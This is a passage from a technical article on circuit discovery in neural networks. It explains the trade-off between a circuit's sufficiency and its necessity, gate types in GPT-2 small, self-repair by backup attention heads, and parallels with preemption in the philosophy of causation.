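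Even if many of these circuits are minimal, they could still be necessary. Having more than one minimal circuit means that none consists only of indispensable components, but a circuit is unnecessary only if a sufficient alternative shares no components with it. Every circuit in the XOR experiments includes the same inputs and output neuron, so no two are disjoint if those count as components. Méloux and colleagues did not report whether any two were disjoint in the hidden layers.

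Uniqueness can also depend on the tolerance. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports on a network whose wiring follows a map of biological neurons. With a tolerance of 0.05, the network's smallest sufficient circuit has 148 neurons, and no other circuit of that size is sufficient. With a tolerance of 0.10, other circuits of 148 and 149 neurons are also sufficient.

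## Why does shrinking a sufficient circuit cost necessity, and the reverse?

The results so far treat each test as pass or fail, but experiments produce scores, and most circuits get a middling score on at least one of the two tests. To make the scores easier to compare, let f(S) be the performance score F(S), rescaled so that f(∅) = 0 with every component ablated and f(M) = 1 for the full network. The sufficiency of a circuit C is then f(C), the faithfulness score from the first section, and its necessity is 1 − f(M ∖ C), the kill score from that section.

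### The interaction between a circuit and the rest

Subtracting one score from the other gives

necessity − sufficiency = 1 − f(C) − f(M ∖ C)

The right-hand side is the interaction between the circuit and the rest of the network. It equals the full network's performance minus the performance of each part alone.

The interaction is zero if the two parts contribute independently. For example, a circuit that supplies 0.7 of the performance, while the rest supplies 0.3, scores 0.7 on both tests. The interaction is negative if the parts duplicate each other. Two full copies of a mechanism each score 1 alone, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The interaction is positive if each part needs the other. Two steps of one computation each score 0 alone, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. The hypothetical circuit in the first section, with a faithfulness of 0.90 and a kill of 0.30, has an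 interaction of −0.60.

This is plain arithmetic, so it holds for any network and any kind of ablation, as long as both tests use the same one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a version of it from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the paths that carry it. They prove that the effect of noising a component equals the effect of denoising it plus an interaction term. (Denoising is the looser of the two sufficiency tests in the first section.) If the score depends smoothly on the residual stream, the interaction term is

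δ_Cᵀ H δ_R

where δ_C is the change that switching prompts makes in the component's output, δ_R is the change it makes in everything that bypasses the component, and H is the average curvature of the score, meaning its matrix of second derivatives. The interaction is therefore zero if the later layers just add the two changes together. It can only arise where something downstream responds to a combination of inputs differently from the way it responds to each input separately.

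How much this matters depends on the task and the prompts. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked attention heads by noising effect and by denoising effect. For subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word, the correlation between the rankings was 0.996. For indirect object identification with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, it was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. They also examined 129 small transformers that the tool Tracr compiled from hand-written programs. Researchers use such networks to benchmark circuit-finding methods because the right answer is known. In 99 of them, the interaction was zero for every component and every pair of inputs, so a method can do well on those networks without having to balance sufficiency against necessity.

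*Query Circuits* (2025) reports a case of positive interaction in circuits for a language model's answers to questions from nine categories of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Circuits found by different discovery methods varied in how well they performed alone, but ablating any of them, even those that performed poorly, left the rest of the model with near-random performance. When neither a circuit nor the rest of the model can do the task alone, the circuit has high necessity and low sufficiency. In this setting, the necessity test can't distinguish circuits that perform well alone from those that don't.

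### What one removal does to each score

The identity compares the two scores for a fixed circuit. To see why shrinking the circuit can worsen only one of them, suppose a researcher moves a component v from C to the rest of the network, R = M ∖ C.

- Sufficiency falls by f(C) − f(C ∖ {v}).
- Necessity falls by f(R ∪ {v}) − f(R).

Removing a component v from the circuit reduces sufficiency by the amount v contributed to the circuit, and reduces necessity by the amount v contributes to everything outside the circuit. These amounts can be very different.

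Suppose a network has two copies of a mechanism, and a circuit contains both. If we remove the second copy from the circuit, the circuit is still sufficient because it has the first. But the second copy is now in the rest of the network, where it can produce the behaviour alone, so the circuit's necessity falls from 1 to 0. Suppose instead that the network needs two steps, P and Q, and the circuit contains both. If we remove Q from the circuit, the circuit is still necessary because Q can't produce the behaviour without P. But the circuit can't produce the behaviour without Q either, so its sufficiency falls from 1 to 0.

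Shrinking a circuit while keeping it sufficient removes spare copies of a mechanism first, and those copies then maintain the behaviour when someone ablates the circuit. Shrinking it while keeping it necessary removes all but one step of a joint computation. Ablating that step still breaks the behaviour, but the step can't produce the behaviour on its own.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues apply this idea to individual edges. They consider a receiver, a component that takes input from several senders, and ask how its effect on the output depends on which incoming edges are intact. As before, an AND gate needs all its inputs and an OR gate needs only one. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share of the effect.

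They built all three from a toy transformer with one layer and two attention heads, each of which outputs 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. If x is the sum of the two outputs, and ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the receiver computes one of the following:

- AND: ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
- ADDER: ReLU(x), with the second head's output raised to 1.5

The AND gate outputs 1 with both heads intact and 0 if either is lost. The OR gate outputs 1 unless both heads are lost. The ADDER outputs 2.5 with both heads, 1 or 1.5 with one, and 0 with neither. The three gates cover the three possible signs of the interaction between the heads: 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for OR, and 2.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 0 for ADDER.

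Chen and colleagues looked for such gates in GPT-2 small by running each search twice on the indirect object task, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only the noising search found it, OR if only the denoising search found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured the receiver's remaining effect on the output in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The last column below shows the result of applying the interaction formula to their figures.

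| Label | Both edges intact | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | +0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.03 |

The labels fit the measurements well and match what researchers already knew about the heads. Inputs to AND gates mostly came from heads with different functions, while inputs to OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as expected of spare copies.

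The labels depend on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain many ADDER edges that the denoising circuit was too small to include, and the procedure will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues found the problem tolerable when both circuits had about the same number of edges, so they kept the sizes equal.

### The smallest circuit for each property

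From these definitions, Chen and colleagues derive how many edges of each gate a circuit needs. **The smallest fully sufficient circuit contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest fully necessary circuit contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.**

The proof considers each type of gate separately. A circuit with one edge of an OR gate already gets the gate's full effect, so adding a second edge only makes the circuit bigger. But the gate keeps working when that one edge is ablated, so a fully necessary circuit must include all of the gate's edges. Ablating one edge of an AND gate is enough to disable it, but a sufficient circuit must include all of its edges. Each edge of an ADDER gate contributes its own share of the effect, so a circuit that omits one loses that share of both its sufficiency and necessity scores.

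Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit of six edges. A₁ and A₂ feed B₁ through an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed B₂ through an OR gate, and B₁ and B₂ feed Z, which adds them. Only Z connects to the output. They say the smallest sufficient circuit can leave out one of the edges into the OR gate, and the smallest necessary circuit can leave out one of the edges into the AND gate. Each of these circuits has five edges, and a circuit that is both sufficient and necessary would need all six.

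However, according to a footnote in the preprint, the result assumes that every receiver feeds the output directly. The illustration breaks this assumption because B₁ and B₂ reach the output only through Z. Cutting the edges B₁→Z and B₂→Z leaves Z with no input, so those two edges are fully necessary by themselves. The five-edge sufficient circuit contains both, so it is also fully necessary without the sixth edge.

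The same shortcut exists wherever an experimenter can cut the connection from a receiver to the output, because that one cut disables any type of gate. In GPT-2 small, 157 edges run into the output: one from each of the 144 heads, one from each of the 12 MLPs and one from the input. Cutting all of them ends every behaviour the model has. Under a monotone test, a researcher could therefore make any sufficient circuit fully necessary by adding at most 157 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. This would be cheating in a sense, since the added edges aren't specific to the task, but it means the edge counts of Chen and colleagues apply only to gates that work in parallel and whose final connections can't be cut.

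### A budget of 60 edges

Where the assumption holds, a limit on circuit size can force a choice between sufficiency and necessity. Suppose a behaviour depends on ten AND gates and ten OR gates, each with three incoming edges, and on 20 ADDER edges, for a total of 80 edges. Suppose also that each gate and each ADDER edge adds 1/40 of the full score.

| Circuit | AND edges | OR edges | ADDER edges | Total | Sufficiency | Necessity |
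| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest fully sufficient | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Smallest fully necessary | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Compromise | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Everything | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A circuit needs 60 edges to be fully sufficient or fully necessary, and all 80 to be both. With 60 edges, its sufficiency and necessity scores can add up to at most 1.75. Starting from the fully sufficient circuit, a researcher can remove two edges from an AND gate and add the two that complete an OR gate. Each swap lowers sufficiency by 0.025 and raises necessity by the same amount, and after ten swaps the circuit is fully necessary.

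The trade-off is real but limited. Even the worst circuit in the table scores 0.75 on the neglected property, because the ADDER edges count towards both properties and each neglected gate still contributes to one score. The loss would be smaller if the ADDER edges carried more of the behaviour, and much larger if the behaviour depended on OR gates alone. In that case, a circuit with one edge from each gate would have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.

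A pass-or-fail test gives very different numbers for the same network. Suppose that a set of edges passes if it reaches 90 per cent of the full score, and that a circuit is necessary if the remaining edges fail. Any five ADDER edges are then necessary, because removing them leaves 87.5 per cent. The smallest sufficient circuit has 48 edges, since it can leave out four whole AND gates. Ablating that circuit leaves four AND gates and ten OR gates running, which give only 35 per cent of the full score. The 48-edge circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary, so there is no trade-off under this test.

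The difference comes from how poorly the rest of the network must perform in each test. In the pass-or-fail version, its performance only has to drop below the cut-off. In the graded version of Chen and colleagues, its performance has to drop to zero, and by that standard the 48-edge circuit has a necessity of only 0.65. A researcher might reasonably want an intermediate standard, such as a circuit that reaches 90 per cent performance alone and leaves the rest of the network with at most 10 per cent, which takes 64 edges.

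### What the search objectives aim for

Most searches, as the first section noted, look for a circuit under a size limit that matches the full network's output. Chen and colleagues write this as a noising objective: on the clean prompt, the output should stay the same when everything outside the circuit C has corrupted activations. A perfect match means that f(C) = 1, which is sufficiency. The denoising objective starts from the corrupted prompt. It minimises the difference between

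- the full network's output on the corrupted prompt, and
- its output on the corrupted prompt when everything outside C has clean activations.

If this difference is zero, the rest of the network can't produce the clean answer without C, even with all the clean information it could have. So f(M ∖ C) = 0, which means C is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda link noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency because they describe the components the experimenter overwrites. In these objectives, the experimenter overwrites everything except the circuit, so the pairing is reversed.

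With the noising objective, a search tends to miss OR edges. Consider an OR gate with inputs A₃ and A₄, and the three families of methods from the first section:

- **Greedy removal** ablates A₃ first, sees no change because A₄ is intact, and drops A₃ for good. When it then ablates A₄, the gate fails, so it keeps A₄. It finds one edge, and the order of the search determines which.
- **Learned masks** also keep one edge. The circuit needs one to match the network's output, and a second would add to its size without improving the match. The starting values of the switches determine which edge survives.
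- **Gradient estimates** find neither edge. They judge each edge with all the others intact. With both inputs on, the toy OR gate is on the flat part of its curve, where a small change in either input does nothing, so both edges get a score of about zero.

Gradient methods can therefore fail to find even a sufficient circuit, which needs one edge from each OR gate. Under the denoising objective, the same failures affect AND gates instead. Greedy removal and learned masks keep one edge from each AND gate, and gradient estimates find none. Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions on the toy transformer.

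A theorem of Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues shows why scoring components one at a time can't fix this. The effect of ablating a set of components is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. For a two-input OR gate, both individual effects are zero and the whole effect comes from the interaction term.

### Experiments on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues' proposed remedy is to add the two objectives together. They tested it with one method from each family: ACDC, which removes edges greedily; EAP, which uses gradients; and Edge Pruning, which learns masks. Each method searched GPT-2 small for circuits of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges on three tasks. The tasks were indirect object identification; a greater-than task, in which the model has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17; and agreement,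 where "Many girls insulted" should be followed by "themselves" and not "herself".

With Edge Pruning, one set of switches could not be trained on the sum of the two objectives, because their gradients can interfere and training then settles on a compromise. Instead, separate switches were trained for each objective and the results were averaged. This is weak evidence that the objectives conflict.

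Necessity was tested by removing each circuit from the model and measuring how well the rest performed. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on the indirect object task after each removal, so a lower number means a more necessary circuit.

| Edges in circuit | ACDC, noising | ACDC, combined | EAP, noising | EAP, combined | Edge Pruning, noising | Edge Pruning, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
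| 100 | 73 | 63 | 74 | 51 | 76 | 66 |
| 500 | 53 | 51 | 61 | 38 | 55 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 33 | 39 | 26 | 32 | 26 |
| 5,000 | 26 | 21 | 29 | 9 | 21 | 11 |

The combined objective produced the more necessary circuit for every method at every size, including the two sizes not shown here. Some of the gains are small, and with 100 edges the reported spread for ACDC is about as large as its gain. EAP gained the most overall, as the theory predicts, because it finds no OR edges with the noising objective. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

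Most of the improvement came from the denoising objective. In all 18 comparisons on this task, removing the circuit found by denoising alone left accuracy within five points of that left by removing the combined circuit. The combined circuits were usually slightly more necessary, even though the denoising objective targets only necessity. Chen and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the individual search methods, such as EAP's failure to find any AND edges by denoising.

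The pattern for sufficiency was different. At equal size, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were clearly more faithful than the denoising circuits. With EAP, however, the combined circuits were much more faithful than the noising circuits, and the added objective improved both sufficiency and necessity.

The theory also predicts that noising circuits will vary from run to run, because the choice of OR edge is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For circuits of 5,000 edges on the indirect object task, pairs of noising circuits disagreed on more edges than pairs of combined circuits, by about 127 with ACDC, 510 with Edge Pruning and 15 with EAP. EAP's small figure fits the theory, because EAP drops every OR edge and so involves no arbitrary choice. The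 extra disagreement is modest for circuits of 5,000 edges, but it appeared for every method, task and circuit size tested.

In a last experiment they tried to remove unwanted behaviour, a use that depends on the circuit being necessary. They searched for the circuit behind a set of harmful responses, which the model reproduced with 93 per cent accuracy, and removed it. Accuracy fell to 29 per cent when the circuit was found with EAP, 31 per cent with Edge Pruning and 13 per cent with the combined objective. They call this a toy experiment and did not report how much the removal damaged the model's other abilities.

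### How steep is the trade-off?

The combined circuits were not noticeably less faithful than noising circuits of the same size, as they should have been if gaining necessity meant giving up a lot of sufficiency. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues list it as a limitation that the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than existing ones, which makes it hard to show that the new method is better and leaves its contribution mainly theoretical. But for the question of a trade-off, this is probably their most informative result, because the OR edges they added must have displaced other edges, and faithfulness hardly fell.

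There are a few likely reasons why no trade-off was visible. A search has to choose between sufficiency and necessity only when the edge budget is tight, and a circuit of 1,000 or 5,000 edges probably contains many that do very little, which the search can replace with OR edges with almost no loss. ADDER edges serve both properties, and ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than AND or OR gates did. Real searches can also cut the edges that run into the output, so they can achieve necessity with fewer edges than the theory allows. The comparison is also fairly coarse, so it could have missed a loss of a few points.

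Some edges labeled ADDER may belong to gates that do something more complicated than addition. In the published version, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that networks may contain other gates, such as XOR, which their procedure can't identify. Changing one input of an XOR gate changes its output whether the inputs start on or off, so noising and denoising would both find its edges, and the procedure would label them ADDER.

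Other experiments also suggest a mild trade-off. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own search, trained for necessity, with Matryoshka Attribution, which trains for sufficiency. They used three models and five tasks, and averaged each score over a range of circuit sizes, giving more weight to small circuits.

| Search | Mean necessity | Mean sufficiency | Lowest necessity | Lowest sufficiency |
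| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained for necessity | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Trained for sufficiency | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The two scores cover different ranges of circuit size, so subtracting one from the other does not give the interaction. On average, training for necessity raised necessity by 0.10 without lowering sufficiency. In the hardest cases, however, each search did better on the property it was trained for, which is consistent with a trade-off. The methods also differ in other ways, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues think it explains the pattern.

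They also made a cleaner comparison by varying the settings of their own search. Starting from larger sets of heads raised necessity and slightly lowered sufficiency in all three models. They think this is because a search that starts from large sets tends to select heads that matter in combination. But each estimated effect was smaller than its standard deviation, so the evidence for even this small trade-off is weak.

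Some behaviours may involve no trade-off. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the edges that four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, use to represent whether something is alive. The sufficient circuits were often large, but ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. A large circuit taken from the top of the same ranking contains those 20 edges, so under a monotone test it is necessary as well as sufficient. If a researcher shrank it, it would stop being sufficient well before it stopped being necessary.

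## What changes when other components take over or cancel out?

The results for monotone tests assume that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Trained networks can violate this assumption, because some components make the right answer less likely and others change what they do when an earlier component fails. Both kinds appear in the circuit for indirect object identification.

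### The indirect object circuit

The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small work in three main steps. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. A middle group moves this information to the end of the sentence and makes later heads attend less to John. Three name mover heads then attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output. Two more heads, the negative name movers, also attend to Mary but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

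To check that they had found every copying head, the researchers ablated the three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had begun to write the correct name. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Four of these attend and copy much as the name movers do, two copy both names equally, and two attend mostly to John. One of the negative heads even began to help. The three heads that normally write the answer therefore have a necessity score of only about 0.05.

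Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and three others. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full network's 3.56, while the 26-head circuit, which includes the same 13 heads, reaches only 3.10. If the pass mark is 90 per cent of the full network's score, or 3.20, the 13-head circuit and the full network pass but the 26-head circuit fails. Adding heads can therefore turn a pass into a fail, so the test is not monotone for heads, as the second section showed for edges.

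But the smaller circuit is much less complete. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or a whole group such as the name movers, from both the circuit and the network, the network kept far more of its score than the circuit did. The 26-head circuit did well on these tests and badly only on the greedy search, where the 13-head circuit did about as badly. Including the backup heads fixed the failures the researchers knew to look for but left others they could not interpret.

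Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the central experiment on their own prompts. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers ablated the name movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This confirms that the change in the backups preserves much of the behaviour. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

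### How much do networks repair themselves?

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

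They ablated one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named player plays, and compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation should also disrupt any later layers that depend on the ablated one. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where later changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

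Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to general text. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Every head in Pythia-1B was ablated on a million tokens of the model's training data, and similar tests were run on other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It was sometimes almost zero and sometimes larger than the head's own contribution, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. An average such as 70 per cent is therefore a poor guide to any particular case.

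Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery than it seems. Repair is usually partial, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones still stand out. That is reasonable for general text, but they acknowledge that repair can be complete on narrow tasks, which are what circuit researchers mostly study. Training on such a task can also increase repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that when researchers fine-tuned a model on indirect object identification, self-repair of one name mover grew steadily until an abrupt shift. A necessity score measured before fine-tuning may therefore not hold afterwards.

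Some behaviours may have no small backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 from each of four models and searched the remaining edges for a replacement. The best candidates had a faithfulness near zero. The search could have missed a backup spread over very many edges, but the result counts against the idea that a network always has another small circuit that can take over.

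### Where the repair comes from

Part of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A head whose output aligns with the other components' outputs makes the stream larger, so ablating it shrinks the divisor and the remaining components affect the logits more. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Normalisation can't explain most of the backup name movers' response, because about 80 per cent of the growth in their effect remained when Gong and colleagues held the divisors fixed.

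Another part of the compensation comes from components that were suppressing the answer. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. If an experimenter ablates the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons often behave this way, although the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern in whole MLP layers, which accounted for almost all the compensation when they ablated layer 23 of 32.

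The negative name movers behave similarly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced the input these heads receive from the name movers with values from a sentence about unrelated people. The negative heads then divided their attention almost equally between Mary and John. Before the replacement, they had attended more to Mary because the name movers had already written "Mary".

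Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this, so that ablation exposes a relationship that was already active. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. They turned those neurons' signal down by degrees, through zero to its opposite, and measured what later components contributed at each step. A backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

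contribution = baseline + γ × signal

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of those 68, the slope was negative, so they supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads also followed lines with negative slopes.

This is good evidence that compensation is gradual, at least on those two tasks. But a component with a negative slope may already have supported the answer in the intact model, as the backup name movers did in Gong and colleagues' model, where they contributed 0.57. Elsewhere, weaker suppression explains only part of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the repair in GPT-2 XL after the ablation of ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, and divides it into weaker suppression, normalisation and the responses of other components. Those other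 responses supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits restored.

Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative account of why networks have spare capacity. The residual stream may hold a provisional answer, with each layer correcting the errors that remain. If the name movers fail, the name is still missing, so a later head that can copy names would add it. As evidence for this account, they point out that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, but they note that some basic kinds of head don't seem to be repaired at all, which counts against it.

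### A component that inhibits its own backup

Niels and Iván reduce the backup problem to three components. The task has two halves, each worth 0.5. A does one half. Either B₁ or B₂ can do the other, but B₁ inhibits B₂ for as long as B₁ is running. Their scores give the following values for sufficiency and necessity:

| Components | Sufficiency | Necessity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {A, B₁} | 1 | 0.5 |
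| {A, B₂} | 1 | 0.5 |
| {B₁} | 0.5 | 0 |
| {B₂} | 0.5 | 0 |
| {A, B₁, B₂} | 1 | 1 |

B₁ and B₂ have identical scores, even though B₁ does half the computation in every normal run and B₂ does none. Every entry would also be the same if they were duplicates in an OR gate, both running all the time, so ablating whole components cannot show that B₂ is dormant. To show that, a researcher has to record B₂'s normal output, or hold B₂ at that output while ablating B₁, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads.

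Inhibition leaves these scores unchanged, so the test is still monotone and all the earlier results hold. With a pass mark of 0.9, for example, {A, B₁} is sufficient and minimal in the ordinary sense. It is also necessary, since B₂ alone scores only 0.5. But {A, B₁} fails Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion because it lacks the backup, as {D, N₁} did in the first section. All three components together pass their minimality criterion.

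The results change if the researcher ablates edges instead of nodes. Adding an edge can make a sufficient circuit insufficient. A circuit with only the edges from A and B₂ to the output scores 1, but adding the edge through which B₁ inhibits B₂ silences B₂ and lowers the score to 0.5. The link between ablation and blocking sets also fails. Cutting only the edge from B₁ to the output leaves B₂ inhibited, so the behaviour fails and that edge counts as necessary, even though the edges from A and B₂ to the output are sufficient without it.

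This explains how Wang and colleagues could find the name movers despite the backups. They changed only what each head sends directly to the output and held the other heads at their normal values, so the backups could not respond. The name movers had a large effect in that experiment but very little effect when they were ablated.

### Two components that cancel

Niels and Iván's other network is the one from the first section, in which A does the whole task and two constant nodes, −1 and +1, cancel each other. Besides confusing the criteria for completeness and minimality, the constant pair distorts the basic necessity test:

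| Components | Sufficiency | Necessity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {A} | 1 | 1 |
| {+1} | 0 | 1 |
| {−1} | 0 | 1 |
| {−1, +1} | 0 | 0 |

The +1 node has nothing to do with the task, but it has a perfect necessity score because removing it leaves the −1 node unbalanced. Removing both constants does no harm. Several results that hold for monotone tests fail here:

- Ablating {+1} ends the behaviour, but {+1} is not a blocking set, because {A} is sufficient and does not contain it.
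- Enlarging a necessary set can make it unnecessary, as happens when {+1} becomes {−1, +1}.
- Ablating each component once would suggest that all three are indispensable, when only A is.
- {A}, {+1} and {−1} are three necessary sets with no overlap. Under a monotone test, every sufficient circuit would then need at least three components, but {A} has one.
- {A} is sufficient even though {+1} is a necessary set disjoint from it.

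Results that don't rely on monotonicity still hold. {A} is the only minimal sufficient circuit, and A is indispensable. The interaction formula also still applies, but it gives 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the +1 node and the rest of the network, the same value it gives for two steps of one computation. From these scores alone, a researcher can't distinguish a step that the task needs from a component that only balances another.

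Mean ablation would solve the problem for this toy network, because the average of a constant is that constant. It would not help when the cancelling outputs vary with the input, and such cancellation seems to be routine. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so its negative heads must have another origin.

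Components outside a circuit can also hurt performance on balance. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a circuit of 189 heads that beats the intact model when it runs alone. The circuit's margin for the right label is 0.89 against the model's 0.55 on one kind of prompt, and 1.26 against 1.14 on another. Researchers therefore can't assume that the missing heads were helping. This does not prove that a pass-or-fail test would be non-monotone, since both the circuit and the model could pass.

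### Must a circuit include its backups?

One side of this dispute argues that if a behaviour survives the loss of its main components, an account of only those components can't explain why. Gong and colleagues therefore call a circuit incomplete if it leaves out the components that take over, and Chen and colleagues likewise require a complete circuit to include every input to an OR gate. Chang and Bergen count a parameter as relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in any ablated version of the model. By that standard, a backup is relevant even if it does nothing in the intact model, and a complete circuit must include it.

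The opposing argument is that a circuit should explain what the network does without intervention, and a dormant backup plays no part in that. McGrath and colleagues point out that the Hydra effect protects the model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use. Rushing and Nanda add that ablation can put a network into states that no input would produce, so some self-repair may be an uninteresting consequence of the experiment. A circuit could also grow very large if it had to include every component that might respond to any possible ablation.

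Backups left out of a circuit are hard to find later. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in an intact network, with the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when ablated alone. Their method ablates the main components first, then ranks the others by how much their effects grow. Given a documented backup name mover and some other head, it ranks the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that uses only the intact model.

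They also checked whether the heads they found make a circuit respond to ablation as the network does. They ablated the name movers in both the circuit and the network and measured how much the logit difference fell in each. The two falls differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding their eight top-ranked heads reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. Another ranking, which picked heads with large effects after the ablation, reduced it further, to 0.18. But ablating those heads disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much, so a smaller difference does not prove that a researcher has found the right backups.

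The case for excluding the backup name movers from the circuit is weaker than the word "backup" suggests, because these heads already contribute to the answer and copy names in ordinary text. A backup that does nothing until the main circuit fails belongs in a claim about what it would take to stop the behaviour, but a description of the normal computation is accurate without it. A researcher can report both by naming the main circuit and separately listing what takes over when it fails.

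### Preemption

Philosophers of causation have argued over the same structure for decades. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people would say Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her. Philosophers call this preemption, because Suzy's throw prevents Billy's from breaking the bottle. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) identifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption in neural networks.

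The example supports both sides of the dispute about backups. Billy did not break the bottle, just as a dormant backup does not produce the answer. But saving the bottle would have required stopping both throws.

Mueller writes that simple ablation would discover the main component but miss the backup, which is true only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, simple ablation misses both, because removing the main component doesn't change the output. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) illustrates this with a small diagram of neurons in which switching off the actual cause leaves the result unchanged because a backup fires. In such cases, the experimenter can detect the main component only by preventing the backup from responding.

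Mueller distinguishes preemption from overdetermination, in which two causes act at once and either would have been enough. Preemption is easier to investigate because researchers can ablate the components they have already found and look for new ones that begin to matter. With overdetermination, there may be no obvious place to start. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of overdetermination in a large language model and thought that the effects of simultaneous causes usually add together. The OR edges that Chen and colleagues later found in GPT-2 small look like overdetermination, since either edge alone preserved nearly all of the joint effect.

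McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that normally produces it or with the layers that would compensate, and suggest that formal theories of actual causation might help. However, *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) argues that the leading theory, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, draws the line between preemption and overdetermination in an anomalous place.

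### An objection from neuroscience

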